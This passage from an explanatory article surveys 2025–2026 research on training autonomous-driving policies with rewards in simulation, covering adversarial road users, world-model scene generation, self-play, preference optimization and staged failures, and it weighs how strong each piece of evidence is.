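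The team also sorted 40 failures from each of MGAIL and BC-SAC by type. The car clipped something with its side in 16 of MGAIL's failures and eight of BC-SAC's, left the road in eight and two, and drove into another vehicle in eight and seven. In six of MGAIL's failures and 15 of BC-SAC's, the car departed from its recorded path and was then hit by a replayed vehicle. A real driver in that vehicle might have braked in some of those cases.

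This is strong evidence that rewards help in difficult traffic but weaker evidence that they help in emergencies, because nearly all of the hardest segments were probably just busy scenes, as in Bronstein and colleagues' experiment. A policy can't learn from emergencies that never occur in simulation, so developers have looked for ways to create them.

### Road users trained to cause trouble

An adversarial road user is a simulated driver or pedestrian that tries to make the policy fail. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes a system called ADV-0, which starts from recorded Waymo scenes:

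1. A traffic model proposes several paths that another vehicle might take.
2. Software estimates the total reward J that the policy would earn against each path, based on its recent drives through the same scene.
3. It picks a path with a probability proportional to e^(−J/τ), so paths that hurt the policy more are more likely. A small τ nearly always selects the worst one.
4. The policy trains against the chosen path. The traffic model also learns to propose harmful paths more often, with a penalty for straying too far from normal traffic.

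The paper tested six reward-learning algorithms. On average, policies trained only with replayed traffic crashed in 20.9% of ordinary test scenes and 37.4% of scenes with ADV-0's attackers. Training against those attackers lowered the rates to 15.9% and 28.9%. The crash rate also fell from 31.0% to 21.7% against simple scripted attacks not used in training, so the policies had learned to handle more than ADV-0's attacks.

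Crash rates also fell for two imitation-trained planners, from 35.7% to 26.3% for PlanTF and from 39.6% to 30.5% for SMART. Both completed more of their routes, so slower driving doesn't explain the gain. They still crashed more often than the policies trained on rewards from the start. The paper suggests that they had trouble recovering from unfamiliar states and reacted late because they plan a whole path before acting.

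The main weakness is the attacker's behavior. If it is too aggressive, the policy may face crashes that nobody could avoid, or learn to guard against actions that real drivers never take. With a very small τ, the attacker overwhelmed the policy early on and training worked less well. The attacker also follows a path chosen before the drive, so it doesn't respond if the policy brakes or honks.

The paper proves a lower bound on the policy's expected reward in real traffic:

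J_real ≥ J_adv − (√2 · γ · V_max / (1 − γ)) · √D

V_max is the largest possible total reward, and D measures how far the attacker's paths differ from the original traffic model's. The bound assumes that real traffic is also close to the original model. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, the subtracted term is larger than V_max unless D is below about 0.00005. The bound therefore provides very little information about any attacker that behaves noticeably differently from normal traffic, and the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

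### Scenes from world models

If a policy uses cameras, the simulator also has to produce images. A *world model* is a network that predicts how a scene will develop, in some cases as video from all the car's cameras. Developers can use one to generate a crash threat that no camera recorded.

In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) generate scenes designed to make a particular planner fail. Because generating video takes a lot of compute, they search for dangerous situations with a lightweight imitation of the planner before rendering any images. They tested the method on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark that stages collision threats in scenes reconstructed from real recordings. Fine-tuning on the generated scenes reduced the collision rate from 28.0% to 12.2% for the planner SparseDrive and from 37.5% to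 19.2% for DiffusionDrive, with little effect on normal driving.

Before fine-tuning, DiffusionDrive had reliably detected the other road user in 95.9% of its collisions, so most of these collisions were due to poor planning. Seyam and colleagues attribute the poor planning to the shortage of such situations in driving logs. But when DiffusionDrive was trained on scenes made to defeat SparseDrive, its collision rate fell by only 6.7 points instead of 18.3. Generated scenes may therefore correct a planner's particular weaknesses without teaching it to avoid collisions in general.

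*CriticalScenes* (2026) found a similar difference between planners. Training on its generated scenes reduced SparseDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP from 52.7% to 28.2%, but UniAD's only from 66.7% to 65.2%. SparseDrive's starting rates differ greatly between the two papers, so their final figures aren't comparable. SparseDrive chooses from a fixed set of candidate paths, which the method expanded from 18 to 27. Without further training, the extra paths raised the collision rate to 57.0%, so the policy also had to learn when to use them. After training, SparseDrive's displacement error rose even though it had fewer collisions.

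A world model's main weakness is that it learns mostly from competent driving. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAFER* that the training data rarely includes what follows a mistake, so the model may predict the wrong outcome when the policy does something no recorded driver did. This is a serious problem for emergencies because a model trained without examples of cars failing to brake may wrongly predict that a pedestrian will get out of the way.

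Speed is another constraint. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye et al., 2026) generates six camera views and a laser scan at 2.3 frames per second on eight data-center GPUs. At that speed, a million simulation steps would take about five days. In the paper's clearest result on rare events, adding 500 synthetic clips of trucks carrying trees to 50,000 real clips raised the share of such trucks that a detector found from 1.0% to 69.7%. A car has to detect a strange vehicle before it can avoid it, but the test didn't involve any driving.

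### Self-play

In *self-play*, copies of one policy drive many of the simulated vehicles and learn from the resulting traffic. Early in training, the copies drive badly and so create emergencies for each other. The simulators usually represent vehicles and lanes as simple shapes, so they run fast enough for very large amounts of practice.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that a system called Gigaflow drove more than 3 million simulated kilometers between incidents in which a car collided or left the road. But Gigaflow's policy was driving among copies of itself, so this is weak evidence of how it would drive among people. The paper also reports that an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's results with other software did not match them.

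Copies of a policy can also develop shared habits that people don't have. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call these "alien driving conventions". For example, two copies might always pass each other at high speed with a few centimeters to spare, which would be safe between copies but would terrify a human. Cornelisse and colleagues add an imitation term based on 30 minutes of human driving, 1/2,500 of the data that comparable imitation methods use. Training took 15 hours on one consumer GPU, and the policies could coordinate with recorded human drivers. *SPACeR* (2025) addresses the same problem by rewarding behavior to which a large model of human traffic assigns high probability.

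Self-play doesn't always improve on simpler methods. *DriveZero* compared a teacher that controlled one car with a self-play teacher that also controlled up to ten others. Their average scores were similar, even though the self-play teacher trained for twice as many updates.

Training in simulation may also miss some kinds of emergency. In *TerraTransfer* (2026), the teacher learns from road maps without any recorded human driving, but learned policies control only the vehicles, while a program places the pedestrians and obstacles. As the learned drivers improve, they presumably stop pulling out carelessly, so emergencies become rare again unless somebody keeps adding bad drivers.

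### Rewards for predicted paths

Many recent camera-based models learn from rewards without driving at all during this stage. They propose a path, software simulates it for a few seconds, and the resulting score guides training. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, do this on NAVSIM with a policy that chooses among 8,192 candidate paths. In the first stage, the target probability of each path is proportional to

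Sim^0.1 · Score

Sim measures how close the path is to the human driver's, relative to the other candidates. Score is the path's NAVSIM rating for safety, progress and comfort. A path that causes a collision with another road user scores zero, so its probability is also zero, no matter how close it is to the human's.

In the earlier example of a stopped vehicle with room on both sides, driving straight ahead would get a probability of zero. If both swerves are equally safe, swerving right would be about 36% as likely as the driver's own swerve to the left. Displacement error instead ranks driving straight ahead above swerving right.

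The second stage uses *direct preference optimization*, which trains on pairs of paths. The preferred path has the highest combined score in a sample from the policy, and the rejected one is an unsafe path that closely resembles the human's. The loss is

−ln σ(β · [ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l))])

where w is the preferred path, l the rejected one, π₀ the policy before this stage, β a constant and σ the logistic function. It falls as the policy makes w more likely relative to l.

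| Training | No at-fault collision | Stays on drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Safety score only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| Both, then preferences | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

The policy caused more collisions when trained on the safety score alone than when trained on imitation alone. Shang and colleagues attribute this to aggressive driving that ignored human intent. The final policy improved on both, but a high NAVSIM score is weak evidence of how a policy handles emergencies. On the closed-loop Bench2Drive routes, the policy succeeded 30.62% of the time, barely more than the 30.00% for TCP, an older model trained by imitation. Shang and colleagues show example images of emergency braking but don't report a separate success rate for it.

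Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, argue that training one network first on imitation and then on rewards makes the two objectives conflict. Their system, PaIR-Drive, trains a separate network on rewards. It starts from the human's path and branches out into alternatives, such as going left or slowing down, then compares the rewards within the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

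Suppose four of five paths end in a crash and get a reward of 0, while the fifth avoids it and gets 0.9. The mean is 0.18 and the standard deviation is 0.36, so the successful path has an advantage of 2 and the others have −0.5. If all five paths crash, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing about how to avoid the crash, so it helps to deliberately generate different paths to make it more likely that at least one succeeds. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes much of the difference in stakes between scenes. In an ordinary scene where one path scores 0.91 and the other four score 0.90, the advantages are again 2 and −0.5.

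On the road, the second network improves the cloned policy's path, and a learned scorer picks the final one. This raised the cloned model Transfuser's NAVSIM score from 84.0 to 89.7, compared with 87.9 for ordinary reward fine-tuning. DiffusionDrive's score rose from 88.1 to 91.2. The no-collision score rose to 99.1 for both models, while the comfort score fell from 100 to between 93 and 94. In one example, the car ahead brakes hard, and DiffusionDrive alone hits it, but the combined system changes lanes. Lian and colleagues don't report how often the two differ in this way across emergencies.

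*RAD-2* (2026) gives more direct figures for dangerous situations. In 512 simulated scenarios selected for safety and held out from training, its reward-trained system collided in 23.4%, compared with 53.3% for ResAD, an existing planner. The at-fault collision rate was 9.2%, compared with 26.4% for ResAD. The two systems differ in more than the reward, so the improvement can't all be attributed to it.

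### Learning from staged failures

Qu and colleagues collected data on driving mistakes in the CARLA simulator. Partly trained policies drive until they crash or break a rule, while an expert program records what it would have done in each state. In some drives, software keeps the throttle on after the expert has decided to brake, but only if the expert could still stop in time. The main dataset contains about 30,000 collisions, far more than any log of human driving of similar length.

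Qu and colleagues use the data to train both a cloned policy and a small world model. The cloned policy suggests actions, and a planner uses the world model to compare them with about 130 alternatives over the next 1.6 seconds. The reward therefore affects the car's choice of action without changing the cloned policy. The next table shows the results as they add each part of the system.

| System | Driving score | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | Vehicle collisions per 100 km |
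|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 0.647 | 19.5 | 27.9 |
| Planning with predicted rewards | 0.620 | 20.6 | 31.7 |
| Adds a collision-risk penalty | 0.702 | 12.7 | 28.3 |
| Adds learning from its own driving | 0.768 | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| Retrained with more failures and staged pedestrians | 0.801 | 5.5 | 16.0 |

Predicted rewards alone did not help, apparently because the usual crash penalty in those rewards was too diluted to change the plan. Predicting collision risk separately worked better. The last row is the most relevant to evasive maneuvers because the added data included pedestrians who stepped into the car's path. Pedestrian collisions fell by more than a third, though the drop is not much larger than the variation between runs. The car also got stuck more often. All these systems received exact positions from the simulator instead of camera images.

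In a second simulator, with opponents generated to cause collisions, the advantage over cloning was smaller. The full system crashed in 31.4% of scenarios, compared with 33.7% for a standard cloned policy. It also drove about 50% farther per scenario, so it had roughly 40% fewer crashes over the same distance. CurricuVLM, which trains directly on generated dangerous scenarios, crashed in 25.1%.

Risk prediction can also suffer from causal confusion. In driving data, hard braking often comes just before a collision, so a network might learn that braking makes a collision more likely. To prevent this, Qu and colleagues penalize the network whenever it predicts a higher risk for the same plan with more braking.

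### Disputes over the reward and the simulator

Researchers disagree about how much a simple reward can achieve. In the BC-SAC experiment, the policy trained on reward alone swerved, accelerated abruptly and covered only 71% to 78% of the human's distance. The Waymo team used imitation to supply what the reward left out. Cornelisse and colleagues also use a minimal reward, but they need very little imitation because their policies train in much more varied traffic. The experiments use different simulators and measures, so they don't settle how much human data is enough.

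Staging emergencies can also make a policy brake too often, because the policy adapts to how often emergencies occur in training. In the example with 100 similar scenes, braking is the better choice on the road if a missed emergency is more than 99 times as bad as a needless stop. If the developer stages an emergency in half of the scenes, braking is the better choice in training when a missed emergency is even slightly worse than a needless stop. A policy trained that way may brake for every van at the curb. Mixing in ordinary driving reduces the problem, but needless braking won't show up in a test made up mostly of emergencies.

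Unrealistic traffic can also teach the wrong response. Qu and colleagues' second simulator uses log playback, in which other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, so they had to switch off the rule that braking never raises the predicted risk while the system learned from its own driving. A policy trained on rewards in such a simulator may learn to brake less than it should on a real road. The simulator also limits how well the learning carries over to new places. In CARLA, learning from its own driving improved the system in the towns where it practiced but not in two new towns.

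Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues enforce safety through fixed rules in the planner rather than through a reward. The policy learns only what they call "desires", such as which gap to merge into. Other systems let the policy plan freely and use a *fallback*, a rule-based program that replaces any action it classifies as unsafe. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) argues that such fallbacks reduce immediate violations but do not model how an encounter between several road users will develop.

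A fixed rule works the first time an emergency occurs, without training on thousands of crashes. But in the parked-car example, the expert could no longer stop after three wrong decisions, so a fallback that waits for an obvious violation may act too late. Rules aren't automatically safer either. On NAVSIM, a rule-based planner with exact knowledge of its surroundings had a no-collision score of 94.6, compared with about 97 to 98 for most of the cloned camera-based models. Fixed rules can be combined with reward training, and the BC-SAC paper says its policy is compatible with a fallback.

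### What developers disclose about deployed cars

Companies publish much more about research models than about how they train the software in cars on the road. Waymo has said that it trains its driving software on rewards in simulation, but Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* presents BC-SAC as a research method and doesn't connect it to the software in its cars.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), from a carmaker, describes training a driving policy with rewards inside a world model that responds to the policy's actions. It reports substantially fewer collisions than with existing driving models. The training and test scenes both come from NAVSIM, and the tests are also simulated, so the results don't show how a customer's car would behave.

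Waymo also publishes comparisons of its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. These are valuable evidence about the safety of the whole system, which includes its sensors, maps, driving software and choice of where to operate. They can't show how much of the difference comes from reward training. Measuring that would require comparing two versions of the same car, one trained with simulated emergencies and one without.
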